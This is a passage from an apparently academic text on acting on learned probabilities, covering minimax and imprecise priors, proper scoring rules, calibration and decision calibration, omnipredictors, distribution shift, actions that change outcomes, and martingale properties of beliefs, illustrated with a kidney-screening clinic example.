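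A Bayesian would object that the minimax rule is also a Bayes rule for a prior of 40%, so a clinic using it acts as if 40% of its patients were sick even if it has good evidence for 20%. Savage counted minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of statistics in his 1971 preface. The defence is that the evidence for 20% may be out of date or come from a different population, and that it is reasonable to accept an extra loss of 0.10 per patient to avoid depending on it. The strength of this defence depends on how often such figures are badly wrong.

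Minimax has a further weakness, which Savage's distinction between loss and negative income addresses. Suppose that being sick adds 5 to the loss whatever the clinic does. This constant doesn't change the Bayes rule, because it affects both actions equally. But the sick now have the larger risk under every rule, so the minimax rule minimizes only their risk and screens everyone. To avoid this, one has to measure each loss from the best result available in that state. Statisticians now usually call this difference regret.

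A set of probabilities is a middle option between one prior and none. De Finetti's argument assumed that the doctor has one price at which she would either buy or sell a ticket. Peter Walley, whose 1991 book developed the theory of imprecise probability, let the two prices differ. The doctor might pay up to 0.10 for a ticket on the disease and refuse to sell one for less than 0.25. Nobody can use these prices to guarantee her a loss, and the gap between them shows how little she knows.

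In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they give black a probability below 1/3. They would also rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow, which suggests a probability above 1/3. No single distribution fits both choices, and together they violate the sure-thing principle. Someone who judges each bet by its worst case over the possible mixtures would make these choices. Savage's followers reply that the choices are a mistake people should correct when they notice it, but this doesn't convince those who still prefer the known odds after thinking it over.

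Training a model several times can produce a set of probabilities. Suppose three runs give a patient 2%, 4% and 12%. At the average, 6%, the expected loss is 0.54 for not screening and 0.94 for screening, so the clinic would not screen him. If the clinic instead compares the worst-case expected loss of each action, it gets 0.98 for screening and 1.08 for not screening, so it would screen him. The worst-case rule is more cautious, and here the 12% estimate determines its choice.

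Sets of priors also fit awkwardly with learning from data. In Lim's example, a policymaker rejects a policy once she works out the worst case separately for each result. The policy's effect in a study population is −2 or +2 with equal probability, and its effect in the population that matters may differ from this by up to 1. She considers many priors, but the average effect is zero under all of them, so before she sees any data, approving the policy has a worst-case expected loss of 0.

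Now suppose the study is perfectly accurate. After a bad result, the worst prior in the set puts the effect at −3, for a loss of 3. After a good result, the worst prior puts it at +1, for a loss of −1. The average loss is 1, compared with 0 before the study, because the two worst cases come from different priors. Any prior that puts the effect at −3 after a bad result must put it at +3 after a good one, because the average effect has to be zero. Lim concludes that working out the worst case after seeing the data is defensible only if the original set already contains every combination of one prior's beliefs after a bad result with another's after a good result. If the policymaker drops the requirement that the average effect be zero, the worst-case loss is 1 both before and after the study.

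A Bayesian can turn the set back into one distribution by putting a prior on its members. Suppose someone is unsure whether to use the uniform prior or the Beta(5, 5) prior for the coin that has landed heads twice. The uniform prior gives a probability of 0.75 for heads on the next toss, and the Beta(5, 5) prior gives 0.58. If she gave the two priors equal weight before the tosses, the posterior predictive probability of heads is 0.675. Having one number avoids the trouble that Lim describes. But she had to choose the equal weights, and if she has no more reason for those than for either prior, the single number doesn't show the uncertainty that the set was meant to express.

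## When acting on learned probabilities gives good results

A clinic that acts on a model's probabilities wants to choose well and to know in advance roughly how much loss to expect. Wrong probabilities can lead to a poor choice or a poor estimate of the loss, and either can happen without the other. The table shows what follows from three possible forecasts for a group of patients of whom 15% have kidney disease, using the earlier losses of 9 for a missed case and 1 for a needless test.

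| Model's probability | Bayes act | Expected loss under the model | Realised loss | Lowest achievable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do not screen | 0.45 | 1.35 | 0.85 |
| 0.15 | Screen | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.30 | Screen | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With a forecast of 5%, the clinic does not test. It expects to lose 0.45 per patient but loses 1.35, and it would have lost only 0.85 by testing everyone. A forecast of 30% is on the correct side of the 10% threshold, so it does not increase the realised loss, but the clinic expects to lose 0.70 per patient and loses 0.85.

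### Scoring a forecast by its Bayes act

The loss that follows from a forecast can also serve as a grade for the forecast. Write a_p for the Bayes act under the probabilities p. The score of p when the state turns out to be z is

s(p, z) = l(a_p, z)

For the clinic, any forecast above 10% scores 0 if the patient is sick and 1 if he is healthy, and any forecast below 10% scores 9 if he is sick and 0 if he is healthy. Every score built this way is proper, whatever the loss. Suppose the forecaster believes q. Her expected score for reporting p is E_q[l(a_p, z)], the expected loss of action a_p under q. Her expected score for reporting q is the expected loss of the best action under q, which can't be higher.

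The clinic's score is proper but not strictly proper, since 0.15 and 0.30 get the same score. Some natural measures of error, such as absolute error, are not proper. In an example from *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017), an urn holds a red, a green and a blue ball, and one is drawn at random. A forecast of 1/3 for each colour has a total absolute error of 4/3 whichever ball is drawn. A forecast of 0 for each colour has a total error of 1, so it always does better, even though one of the balls must be drawn. No decision problem could produce this score, because scores that come from decisions are always proper.

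If states really come from a distribution q, the expected score splits into two parts:

E_q[s(p, z)] = h[q] + E_q[l(a_p, z) − l(a_q, z)]

Here h[q] is the lowest expected loss under q, which we used earlier to measure uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, following work by Philip Dawid in 1998, treats h[q] as the dispersion of the data and the other term as the excess loss from acting on p instead of q. For the 5% forecast, the expected loss of 1.35 is the sum of a dispersion of 0.85 and an excess loss of 0.50. The earlier splits of squared error and log loss are special cases of this one.

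Better beliefs can reduce only the excess loss. Reducing the dispersion takes more information about each patient, such as a blood test. The model's own uncertainty, h[p], is 0.45 here and equals neither term. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that, under squared error, h[p] is a Bayes estimate of the realised loss if the model is meant to describe the source of the data. But the estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate.

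### Averaging over thresholds

A clinic that knows its losses can use them to grade forecasts, but a developer who sells one model to many clinics needs a grade that works for several thresholds at once. The familiar proper scores do this. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method of comparing forecasters that includes as special cases every proper score for a yes/no event and every decision between two actions.

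Levinstein explains the result by building a score up from single decisions. Any two-action problem can be rescaled so that acting needlessly costs c and failing to act when the event happens costs 1 − c, where c is the threshold. (Dividing the clinic's losses by 10 gives 0.1 and 0.9.) Now let the threshold vary, and give each c a weight m(c) for how likely the decision is and how much is at stake in it. Someone with forecast p fails to act at every threshold above p, and acts at every threshold below it. The total loss is therefore

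if the event happens: ∫ from p to 1 of (1 − c) m(c) dc

if it does not: ∫ from 0 to p of c m(c) dc

With m(c) = 2 for all thresholds, these equal (1 − p)² and p², the squared error of the forecast, or Brier score. With m(c) = 1/(c(1 − c)), they equal −log p and −log(1 − p), which is log loss. The weight in log loss grows without limit near 0 and 1, so log loss penalizes mistakes about near-certainties much more heavily than the Brier score does. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a study of ways to combine several forecasts, confirmed the identity on simulated bets, where the weighted area between two cost curves matched the difference in log score to four decimal places.

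The right weighting depends on the decisions someone expects to face. Levinstein points out that the difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of a house fire matters a great deal to a person buying insurance, which favours something like log loss. Most decisions about rain depend on whether its probability is above or below about a half.

A developer who picks a model by its average performance over all thresholds can pick the wrong one for a particular clinic. In an invented example, half the patients have a 15% risk and half have a 60% risk.

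| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast where the true rate is 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Forecast where the true rate is 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Excess Brier score | 0.002 | 0.045 |
| Excess log loss | 0.014 | 0.156 |
| Excess screening loss, threshold 10% | 0.25 | 0 |

The clinic should buy model B, even though both standard scores strongly favour model A, because B's large error lies between 60% and 90%, where the clinic would screen anyway.

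Doctors have made this complaint about the Brier score, and Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, answer it by averaging only over a plausible range of thresholds. For thresholds between 5% and 20%, model A still has an excess of 0.002 and model B has none. (Their statement of the Brier result omits the factor of 2 in m(c).) They also used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three machine-learning conferences in 2024, and found that more than half the papers at two of them reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% log loss. Accuracy evaluates decisions only at a threshold of one half. For a disease that affects 15% of patients, a model that gives everyone a low probability is 85% accurate, but a clinic that followed it would miss every case.

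### What calibration guarantees

Nobody knows the true probability for an individual patient, so the excess loss is hard to measure directly. Calibration is easier to check, and it is enough for a useful guarantee. Let w(p) be the share of patients who receive forecast p, and let a(p) be the action that some rule takes on seeing p. If the forecasts are calibrated, a fraction p of the patients with forecast p are sick, so the average realised loss of the rule is

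Σ_p w(p) [p · l(a(p), 1) + (1 − p) · l(a(p), 0)]

The expression in brackets is also the expected loss that the clinic would compute from the forecast. So for every rule that uses only the forecast, the realised loss equals the predicted loss on average. The Bayes act minimises each bracket and therefore the total. Someone who has only calibrated forecasts to go on thus does best by treating them as true. Simeone gives the proof for any number of states, where calibration has to hold for the whole predicted distribution.

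*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) states that forecasts are calibrated if and only if taking the Bayes act under them leaves no swap regret in any decision problem. Swap regret is the loss a person could have avoided in hindsight by a rule of the form "whenever I did this, I should have done that instead". For instance, suppose 25% of the patients with a forecast of 15% are sick. A person who has to name a probability under squared error would have reduced their average loss on those patients by 0.01 by naming 25% instead.

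The guarantee compares only rules that use the forecast, and the forecast may contain very little information. A model that ignores its input and always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated. In a population where 20% are sick, a forecaster who always gives 20% leads the clinic to screen everybody, at a loss of 0.80 per patient, as predicted. A forecaster who uses the earlier screening questionnaire gives 36% or 4% and is also calibrated, but the clinic's loss falls to 0.50 per patient, again as predicted.

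A badly calibrated model can even lead to better decisions than a calibrated one. Suppose a model gives 90% to flagged patients and 2% to the rest. The clinic takes the same actions as with the calibrated questionnaire, so it loses 0.50, much less than with the base rate. But it would have expected to lose only 0.14. This is why developers look for sharpness (forecasts that vary a lot from case to case) as well as calibration.

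A calibrated forecast can also be too low for one group and too high for another. If equal numbers of men and women get a forecast of 15%, and 25% of the men and 5% of the women are sick, the forecast is calibrated. The clinic screens them all, with an average loss of 0.85. Screening only the men would reduce the average loss to 0.60, but the guarantee does not cover that rule because it uses the patient's sex as well as the forecast.

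### Measuring calibration from a sample

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, the average gap between forecast and frequency. It is hard to estimate from data because a model may give each patient a slightly different forecast, such as 0.1473. Each forecast then occurs once, so its frequency in the sample is 0 or 1. Analysts group nearby forecasts into bins, but the estimate depends on how many bins they choose.

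The same problem affects swap regret. Bairaktari and colleagues consider a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. A rule chosen in hindsight can replace each forecast with the outcome that followed it, so the apparent swap regret under squared error is at least 1/9, however large the sample. They conclude that no measure can both limit the regret of everyone who acts directly on the forecasts and shrink to zero on samples from a calibrated forecaster.

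Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proposed checking calibration over intervals of forecasts, such as all those between 10% and 30%. One can estimate this calibration error from a sample, and it has consequences for decisions. Bairaktari and colleagues object that the check covers only rules chosen in hindsight that preserve the order of the forecasts, so it can miss a model whose forecasts are too high in some ranges and too low in others.

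Their own solution has the decision-maker randomly round the forecast to a grid and then take the Bayes act for the rounded number. With a grid of eighths, a forecast of 0.17 becomes 0.25 with probability 0.36 and 0.125 otherwise, which keeps its average at 0.17. Rounding puts many cases on each grid point, so their outcomes can be averaged. Halving the new measure's error takes a little over four times as much data, compared with eight times for the best binned version of the usual measure.

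If the new measure equals α, someone who rounds the predictions to a suitable grid has a swap regret of at most 4α. This bound assumes utilities between 0 and 1, but the clinic's losses run from 0 to 9, so an α of 0.01 allows a regret of up to 0.36 per patient. That is large compared with the 0.50 the clinic loses under a good policy. A bound that treats all decision problems alike is loose for decisions where one rare mistake causes a very large loss.

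Sampling error matters even for a single group of patients. Suppose a clinic estimates the disease rate from n similar past patients and uses it to calculate the expected loss of a given action. Simeone notes that when n is large, the true expected loss is higher than this estimate about half the time. He recommends taking a set of probabilities around the estimated rate, wide enough to contain the true one with high confidence, and choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss over that set.

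For a yes/no state and 95% confidence, the half-width he gives is √((2 log 2 + log 20)/(2n)), or 0.047 for 1,000 patients. If 50 of them were sick, the true rate could be as high as 9.7%. The worst-case expected loss is then 0.87 without screening and about 1.00 with it, so the clinic does not screen. It can say with 95% confidence that its expected loss is at most 0.87, compared with the simple estimate of 0.45.

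### Calibration for the decisions that people face

With more than two states, checking full calibration takes an impractical amount of data. A model that classifies skin lesions into seven conditions outputs seven probabilities. Even if it rounded them to tenths, there would be 8,008 possible forecasts, and the check would need enough patients who received each one.

*Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes a weaker condition, defined for a set of loss functions that clinics might have. A model is decision calibrated for this set if the loss a clinic computes from the forecasts equals the loss it actually incurs, on average over patients. This must hold for every loss in the set, combined with every rule that is a Bayes rule for some loss in the set. A clinic can then trust its predicted average loss, and it cannot do better on average by switching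 from its own Bayes rule to the Bayes rule for another loss in the set.

Decision calibration includes some familiar kinds of calibration. The kind researchers most often report for language models requires only that a model's top answer be right as often as its stated confidence. This is equivalent to decision calibration for problems in which a person either gives an answer or says "I don't know", and all wrong answers are equally bad. It therefore supports using a confidence threshold to decide when to abstain, but it doesn't give the same assurance to a doctor for whom mistaking a melanoma for a mole is much worse than the reverse.

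Zhao and colleagues prove that decision calibration is feasible for all losses with a limited number of actions, K. An action's expected loss is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so the boundaries between the regions where different actions are best are flat. It is therefore enough to check that, however such boundaries divide the space of forecasts into K regions, the average forecast in each region is close to the average outcome there. Their algorithm finds the division where these averages differ most, shifts the forecasts in each region by the average error there, and repeats. The number of cases it needs grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and states, and the squared error of the forecasts does not increase, apart from sampling error.

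Zhao and colleagues tested this on photographs of skin lesions, with a network that was right about 90% of the time. A hospital choosing between treatment and no treatment, with losses based on medical knowledge, would usually have lost far more than the network's probabilities implied. After recalibration, the predicted and true losses almost matched. Over 500 randomly generated losses with three actions, recalibration also narrowed the gap between predicted and true loss but reduced the true loss only slightly, so it mainly made the hospital's estimate of its losses more accurate. The benefit was smaller for a task with 1,000 classes. Zhao and colleagues also warn that the guarantee applies to a hospital treating many patients, and the hospital cannot extend it to each patient.

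### One predictor for many losses

Decision calibration adjusts a trained model so that its forecasts are calibrated for many losses, but a calibrated forecast can still be uninformative, like the base rate. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) also compares the predictor's losses with those of a family C of simple rules, such as all linear functions of the patient's measurements. An omnipredictor is a single model whose probabilities can be adapted to any loss in a fixed family, giving an average loss almost as low as that of the best rule in C for that loss. The user adapts them with a simple function of the forecast, in essence by taking the Bayes act, without looking at the data again.

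Acting on the true probabilities would give good decisions for any loss function, but nobody can learn them in general. Acting on a fitted logistic regression isn't reliable either when the model is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues give an example with two measurements in which the best linear rule weights them differently as the loss from a false positive changes, so rescaling the output of one such rule can't recover another.

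Multicalibration, which researchers introduced to prevent unfair treatment of subgroups, yields omnipredictors. A multicalibrated model is calibrated, and among patients who receive the same forecast, no rule in C is correlated with the disease. Suppose a rule in C takes action t(x) on patient x. Among patients with the same forecast, the average of t(x) is then the same for the sick as for the healthy. If the loss is convex (its graph in the action curves upward or is straight), replacing t(x) by this average can't raise the average loss in either group. So some constant action is at least as good as the rule for these patients, and since the Bayes act is the best constant action, it is also at least as good as the rule.

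For the disease that affects 20% of light patients, 5% of middle-weight ones and 20% of heavy ones, a flat forecast of 15% is calibrated, and weight has no correlation with the disease. If C contains only linear functions of weight, the flat forecast is an omnipredictor. If the clinic's chance of screening a patient is a linear function of weight, it can do no better than screening everyone, which gives an average loss of 0.85. But leaving out the middle group would reduce the average loss to 0.68. Adding the rule "is in the middle group" to C means the flat forecast is no longer multicalibrated, and the training procedure has to split the patients.

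An omnipredictor is therefore only as good as the family of rules it is compared with. Gopalan and colleagues also show that the link fails for some non-convex losses and when C includes yes/no rules made by applying a threshold to its functions. For convex losses that do not change too steeply, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) confirms that efficient omnipredictors exist for any family of rules and any data distribution. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) studies a forecaster that makes a sequence of public predictions for many people with different goals, and how closely each person's regret can match what they would have achieved with their own learning algorithm.

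### Training with the loss in view

Developers who already know the loss may prefer to train for it directly. In decision-focused learning, they adjust a model to lower the realised loss of the actions its forecasts lead to. Priya Donti, Brandon Amos and Zico Kolter proposed a version in 2017 that computes how a small change in the forecast alters the optimal action and then how the altered action changes the loss. For a yes/no action, the loss stays constant until the forecast crosses the threshold, where it jumps, so developers have to train on a smoothed substitute.

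Training a model for a specific decision threshold helps most when the model is too simple to be right everywhere. Suppose a disease affects 5% of light patients, 5% of middle-weight patients and 35% of heavy patients, the three groups are equally large, and the model's forecast must be a straight line in weight. The line with the smallest squared error gives 0%, 15% and 30%, which wrongly puts middle-weight patients above a 10% threshold. A line trained for that threshold might give 1%, 8% and 15%, which puts all three groups on the correct side.

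| | Light | Middle | Heavy | Average loss, threshold 10% | Average loss, threshold 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5% | 5% | 35% | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| Trained on squared error | 0% | 15% | 30% | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Trained for the 10% threshold | 1% | 8% | 15% | 0.52 | 0.45 |

The line trained for the decision makes all the right choices at the 10% threshold, although its forecast for heavy patients is less than half the true rate. Its forecasts therefore work for that clinic's decision but aren't beliefs that other clinics could rely on. If the clinic with the 25% threshold used them, it would leave the heavy patients untested and lose 0.45 per patient instead of 0.32.

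Loss-calibrated inference, which Simon Lacoste-Julien, Ferenc Huszár and Zoubin Ghahramani introduced in 2011, applies a similar idea to Bayesian models. Exact posteriors are often too expensive to compute, so statisticians replace the posterior p with a simpler distribution r. The standard method picks the r with the smallest divergence KL(r‖p), regardless of the decision, and may ignore an unlikely region in which a mistake would be disastrous. For a positive utility u, the following inequality connects the approximation to the decision:

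log E_p[u(a, θ)] ≥ E_r[log u(a, θ)] − KL(r‖p)

Lacoste-Julien and colleagues choose r and a together to make the right-hand side as large as possible. The two sides are equal when r is proportional to p times u, so the method moves probability towards parameter values where the action does well. Suppose the state is whether a patient has a disease, the probability of disease is 15%, and the utility is 10 minus the clinic's loss. The best r gives the disease a probability of 16.4% for the action "screen" and 1.7% for "do not screen". The method still correctly chooses to screen, because the expected utility is 9.15 for screening and 8.65 for not screening. But both percentages depend on the utility and would change if it were 20 minus the loss, so neither is a belief about the patient. Combining either one with a loss would count the loss twice.

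### New cases that differ from the old ones

The guarantees so far apply only to patients drawn from the same population as those used for checking. A clinic in another town may have a different share of sick patients. The questionnaire's forecasts of 36% and 4% are calibrated where 20% of patients are sick, but where 50% are sick, the correct figures are 69% and 14%. A clinic there that relied on the original forecasts would not screen unflagged patients, at an average loss of 1.29 each, compared with 0.86 if it screened them.

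If sick people tend to give the same answers to the questionnaire in both towns, and healthy people do too, Bayes' rule can correct the forecasts. The odds of disease before the questionnaire are four times as high in the new town (1 to 1 instead of 1 to 4), so the rule multiplies each forecast's odds by four. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) builds on Schervish's result to compare models for such uses, but it fixes the cost ratio and averages over possible shares of sick patients.

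The mix of patients can also change while the risk for each kind of patient stays the same. A model that gave the true rate for every profile would still be calibrated, but one that is only calibrated on average may not be. For example, the forecast of 15% covers equal numbers of men with a 25% risk and women with a 5% risk. The model still gives 15% in a clinic where nine in ten of these patients are women, but only 7% of them are sick, so the clinic should not screen the group as a whole.

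Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020), in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting*, study how to avoid forecasts that are systematically wrong for a subgroup. They prove that no finite dataset can verify that an ordinary forecaster is calibrated for each individual, essentially because an individual profile rarely appears more than once. They therefore let the forecaster randomise. For a numerical outcome such as a blood measurement, it might output a median that, for every patient, is too high on half of its random draws and too low on the other half, so that no subgroup faces a systematic error.

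In a simulated game, a bank approved loans based on predicted credit risk while its customers learned to exploit its mistakes. The bank lost less with a randomised forecaster of this kind. The drawback of this protection is that randomising replaces a consistent error with a variable one. Averaging several random forecasts to remove the noise also removes the protection. A forecaster can satisfy the condition and still be useless, so training has to reward sharp forecasts as well.

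Neither correction helps if the relation between the inputs and the disease changes, for example when a new drug raises the risk for people with no other signs of illness. Detecting such a change requires outcomes from the new situation.

### Actions that change the outcome

Screening a man for kidney disease does not affect whether he already has it. The formula for the Bayes act relies on this, because it averages every action's loss over the same probabilities. Levinstein makes the assumption explicit in deriving scores from decisions, and notes that your probability of a promotion is different from your probability of a promotion supposing you bribe your boss. When an action affects the state, each action needs its own probabilities:

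Bayes act = argmin over a of Σ_z P(z | do(a)) l(a, z)

The notation do(a), due to Judea Pearl, means that someone brings about action a, as opposed to merely observing that it happened.

In a well-known failure of this kind, researchers in the 1990s trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported in 2015 that one of the models had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to treat them at home would have denied them that care. The researchers chose not to use their most accurate model, a neural network, because it might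 have learned the same pattern and similar ones they didn't know about.

A hypothetical example shows why a check on past data would not catch this. Suppose 95% of the patients with asthma received intensive care and 5% of those died, while 25% of the rest died. The overall death rate is then 6%, and a model that predicts 6% is perfectly calibrated. Suppose also that a death has a loss of 100 and intensive care has a loss of 5.

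| | Using 6% for both actions | Using a probability for each action |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 6 + 5 = 11 | 5 + 5 = 10 |
| Treatment at home | 6 | 25 |

If we use the same probability of death with and without intensive care, intensive care can never be worth its cost, because we have assumed that it saves nobody. In practice, hospitals avoid this problem by treating anyone above some level of risk, but this assumes that patients at higher risk benefit more from treatment, which the data may not support.

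Estimating the probability of an outcome under each action is harder than predicting the outcome. The 25% in the example is the right figure for treatment at home only if the patients who missed intensive care were otherwise like the rest. If doctors had treated the mildest cases at home, more than 25% of all patients with asthma would die without intensive care. A randomised trial removes this difficulty. Without one, analysts have to compare patients who are alike in every factor that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome, which is possible only if the records include all those factors.

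Acting on predictions can also make them come true. Suppose 40% of one group of patients and 10% of another die when treated, and a model predicts these risks correctly. A hospital decides that treatment is too burdensome for patients with a risk above 30%, so it stops treating the first group, and 80% of them die. A common measure of a model's performance is the chance that it ranks a patient who died above one who survived, counting ties as half. If the groups are equally large, this rises from 0.70 to 0.85, although 40 more of every 100 patients in the first group have died.

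In 2023 Wouter van Amsterdam and colleagues formally described such cases, in which using a model harms patients even though it still distinguishes well between high and low risks after deployment. A calibration check would expose the problem at first, because the model predicts a 40% risk of death for a group in which 80% now die. But the usual response is to refit the model to recent data. The new model predicts 80%, the hospital continues to withhold treatment, and the forecasts are calibrated from then on. Juan Perdomo and colleagues had described this kind of stable point in 2020, where a model is the best fit to the data that its own use produces.

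Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, since deploying it cannot have changed the outcomes. The result applies to outcomes that treatment could influence, so it does not apply to a calibrated rain forecast or a test for a disease that is already present. For treatment decisions, a hospital should therefore judge a model by whether patients do better when doctors use it. The hospital could test this by assigning the model to randomly chosen wards, but not by comparing the model's forecasts with later deaths.

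## Whether predictions change with new evidence as beliefs should

A calibration check tests the probability a model gives now, but not how that probability will change when new evidence arrives. Suppose one person has seen one head in two tosses of a coin and another has seen twenty heads in forty. With a uniform prior, the probability of heads on the next toss after k heads in n tosses is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is 0.5 for both people. If that toss lands heads, the first person's probability of heads on the toss after that rises to 3/5, or 0.6, while the second person's rises only to 22/43, or about 0.51.

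In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content, which is the present prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations the belief counts for. A single prediction shows only the content, so it can't separate the two people's beliefs, which share a content of 0.5 but have weights of 2 and 40.

### Today's prediction and the average of tomorrow's

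A sequence of outcomes is exchangeable if changing its order never changes its probability. The coin flips in de Finetti's theorem are one example, and the outcomes of patients who join a trial in random order are another.

Exchangeable predictions have the martingale property: today's prediction equals the average of the predictions one might make tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is today. After two heads, the probability of heads is 0.75. A third head would raise it to 4/5 and a tail would lower it to 3/5, so the average is

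0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.75

The left-hand side is the probability that the fourth toss lands heads, which happens if the next two tosses are head-head or tail-head. The third toss lands heads if they are head-head or head-tail. Tail-head and head-tail both have probability 0.15 because order doesn't matter, so the third and fourth tosses are equally likely to land heads. The same argument works for any later toss.

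Now suppose a predictor also gives heads a probability of 0.75 after two heads, but would give 0.95 after a third head and 0.6 after a tail. Weighted by the predictor's own probabilities for the third toss, these average 0.86. Each prediction might look reasonable alone, but together they give heads a probability of 0.75 on the third toss and 0.86 on the fourth, although the predictor has no evidence that distinguishes the two tosses.

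The martingale property is weaker than exchangeability. Suppose a predictor moves a fifth of the way towards 1 after each head and a fifth of the way towards 0 after each tail. From any probability p, its average movement is 0.2 × [p(1 − p) − (1 − p)p] = 0, so it has the martingale property. But if it starts at 0.5, it gives tail-head-head a probability of 0.104 and head-tail-head only 0.096, because recent tosses count for more. Exchangeability requires these probabilities to be equal. The average movement would also be zero with any other fraction in place of a fifth, so the martingale property rules out a predictable direction of change but doesn't fix the size of the changes. Even a predictor that always gives 0.5 has the property, and a Bayesian who is certain that the coin is fair would predict this way.

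*Martingale Score* (2025) tests this property without needing correct answers. It regresses the change in a model's belief on its starting belief. A positive slope, which the paper calls belief entrenchment, means that high probabilities tend to rise further and low ones to fall further. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the same regression to language-model agents and interprets a negative slope as over-reaction. It also compares how far beliefs move with how much their uncertainty falls. In the screening example, a questionnaire changes a 20% probability of disease to 36% or 4%, with equal chances. The squared change is 0.0256 either way, and the uncertainty, p(1 − p), falls on average from 0.16 to 0.1344, also by 0.0256. For a Bayesian these two quantities are equal on average, so beliefs that move more on average than their uncertainty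 falls are over-reacting.

Both tests assume that the evidence comes up as often as the agent expects. Suppose a model gives 90% to claims that are true only 70% of the time, and then receives a signal that is right in 80% of cases. Exact Bayesian updating moves the probability to 97% if the signal is favourable and to 69% if it isn't. By the model's own probabilities, the updated probability averages 90%, but the favourable signal actually comes up less often than the model predicts, so the average is 87%. The regression would record over-reaction when the fault was an overconfident starting belief.

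### Valuing evidence before it arrives

Deciding whether to gather evidence depends on what one would believe after seeing it. Where 20% of patients are sick, the screening questionnaire lowers the clinic's loss from 0.80 to 0.50 per patient, so it is worth up to 0.30 per patient. The clinic can calculate this before anyone fills in the questionnaire by finding the belief and best action that would follow each possible answer, then averaging the losses.

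*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* calls this quantity the expected uncertainty reduction:

EUR = h[p_n] − E[h[p_{n+m}]]

Here h is the lowest expected loss under given beliefs, p_n is the current predictive distribution, and p_{n+m} is the predictive distribution after m more observations. Economists and statisticians have long used a special case, called the "expected value of sample information".

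The martingale property keeps this calculation from making evidence look harmful in advance. For the clinic, h is the smaller of 9p and 1 − p. This function is concave, so the average of h over several beliefs never exceeds h at their average, which is the present belief when the property holds. Suppose instead that a model gives a patient 4%, but its simulated future predictions are 2% and 18%, equally often. The expected loss is 0.36 now and 0.50 after the simulated evidence, so the clinic would turn down a free test. Violating the property can also make evidence look too valuable. If the model's prediction would rise to 60% after a flag, instead of 36%, and the clinic trusted that prediction, it would value the questionnaire at 0.42 instead of 0.30.

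Even a perfectly coherent model can give bad estimates of the value of evidence. That value is defined by averaging over the data that the world will produce, but a decision-maker usually has to simulate the data with the model, and often has to approximate how the model would learn from it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* isolates the error from simulating the data by using tosses of a fair coin and exact Bayesian inference. The estimates were poor after few tosses and improved with more.

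A model's beliefs can satisfy the martingale property exactly and still be wrong about how further evidence will change its uncertainty. Suppose a model with a uniform prior on a coin's bias is updated on two heads from a fair coin. The entropy of its prediction for the next toss is 0.56 nats, and the expected entropy after unlimited further tosses, under the model's posterior, is 0.46. Because the coin is fair, the prediction will instead converge to 0.5, where the entropy is 0.69. The entropy therefore rises by 0.13 rather than falling by 0.10.

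Looking only one observation ahead was more accurate than looking further ahead in the paper's experiments. This may explain why such estimates work well for choosing which example to label next, even though they are unreliable for predicting what unlimited data would show.

### Uncertainty about a parameter, from predictions alone

Textbooks usually go from a prior to a posterior and then to a prediction. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, reverse this order. They argue that we are uncertain about a parameter only because we haven't seen all the observations. For example, someone who had seen infinitely many tosses of a coin would know its bias.

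Their method fills in the missing observations by simulation. After two heads, a program simulates a third toss with a 0.75 probability of heads, adds it to the data, recalculates the prediction and simulates a fourth. After thousands of tosses, the share of heads settles near some value. The program records that value, returns to the original two heads and starts again. The recorded values form a distribution over the coin's bias.

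With the rule (k + 1)/(n + 2), this distribution has density 3θ², which is the posterior that Bayes' rule gives under a uniform prior. About 27% of the runs settle above 0.9. Joseph Doob proved the general result in 1949. Fong and colleagues illustrated it with ten draws from a normal distribution. Many times, they extended these ten draws with 1,000 simulated ones, and the final estimates had almost exactly the distribution that the standard formula gives.

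The simulation uses a rule for the next prediction and no explicit prior. Fong and colleagues therefore allow non-Bayesian rules and call the resulting distribution a martingale posterior. It equals the ordinary posterior when the rule is Bayesian. The simulated predictions must converge, and the average of their limits must equal the present prediction. The martingale property guarantees both. A rule that isn't exchangeable can meet these conditions, but then the order of the data may affect the answer.

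The parameter doesn't have to belong to a model. A shop that wants the median delay of its parcels can simulate future parcels and take the median of each completed set. The user then needs beliefs only about things people can observe. But the prediction rule now takes the place of the prior. Suppose the rule predicts heads with a probability equal to the share of heads so far, which for general data is called the Bayesian bootstrap. After two heads, every simulated toss lands heads, so the share of heads is 1 in every run and the method shows no uncertainty about the coin after only two tosses. Fong and colleagues accept that choosing the rule is subjective, but consider it no more so than choosing a likelihood.

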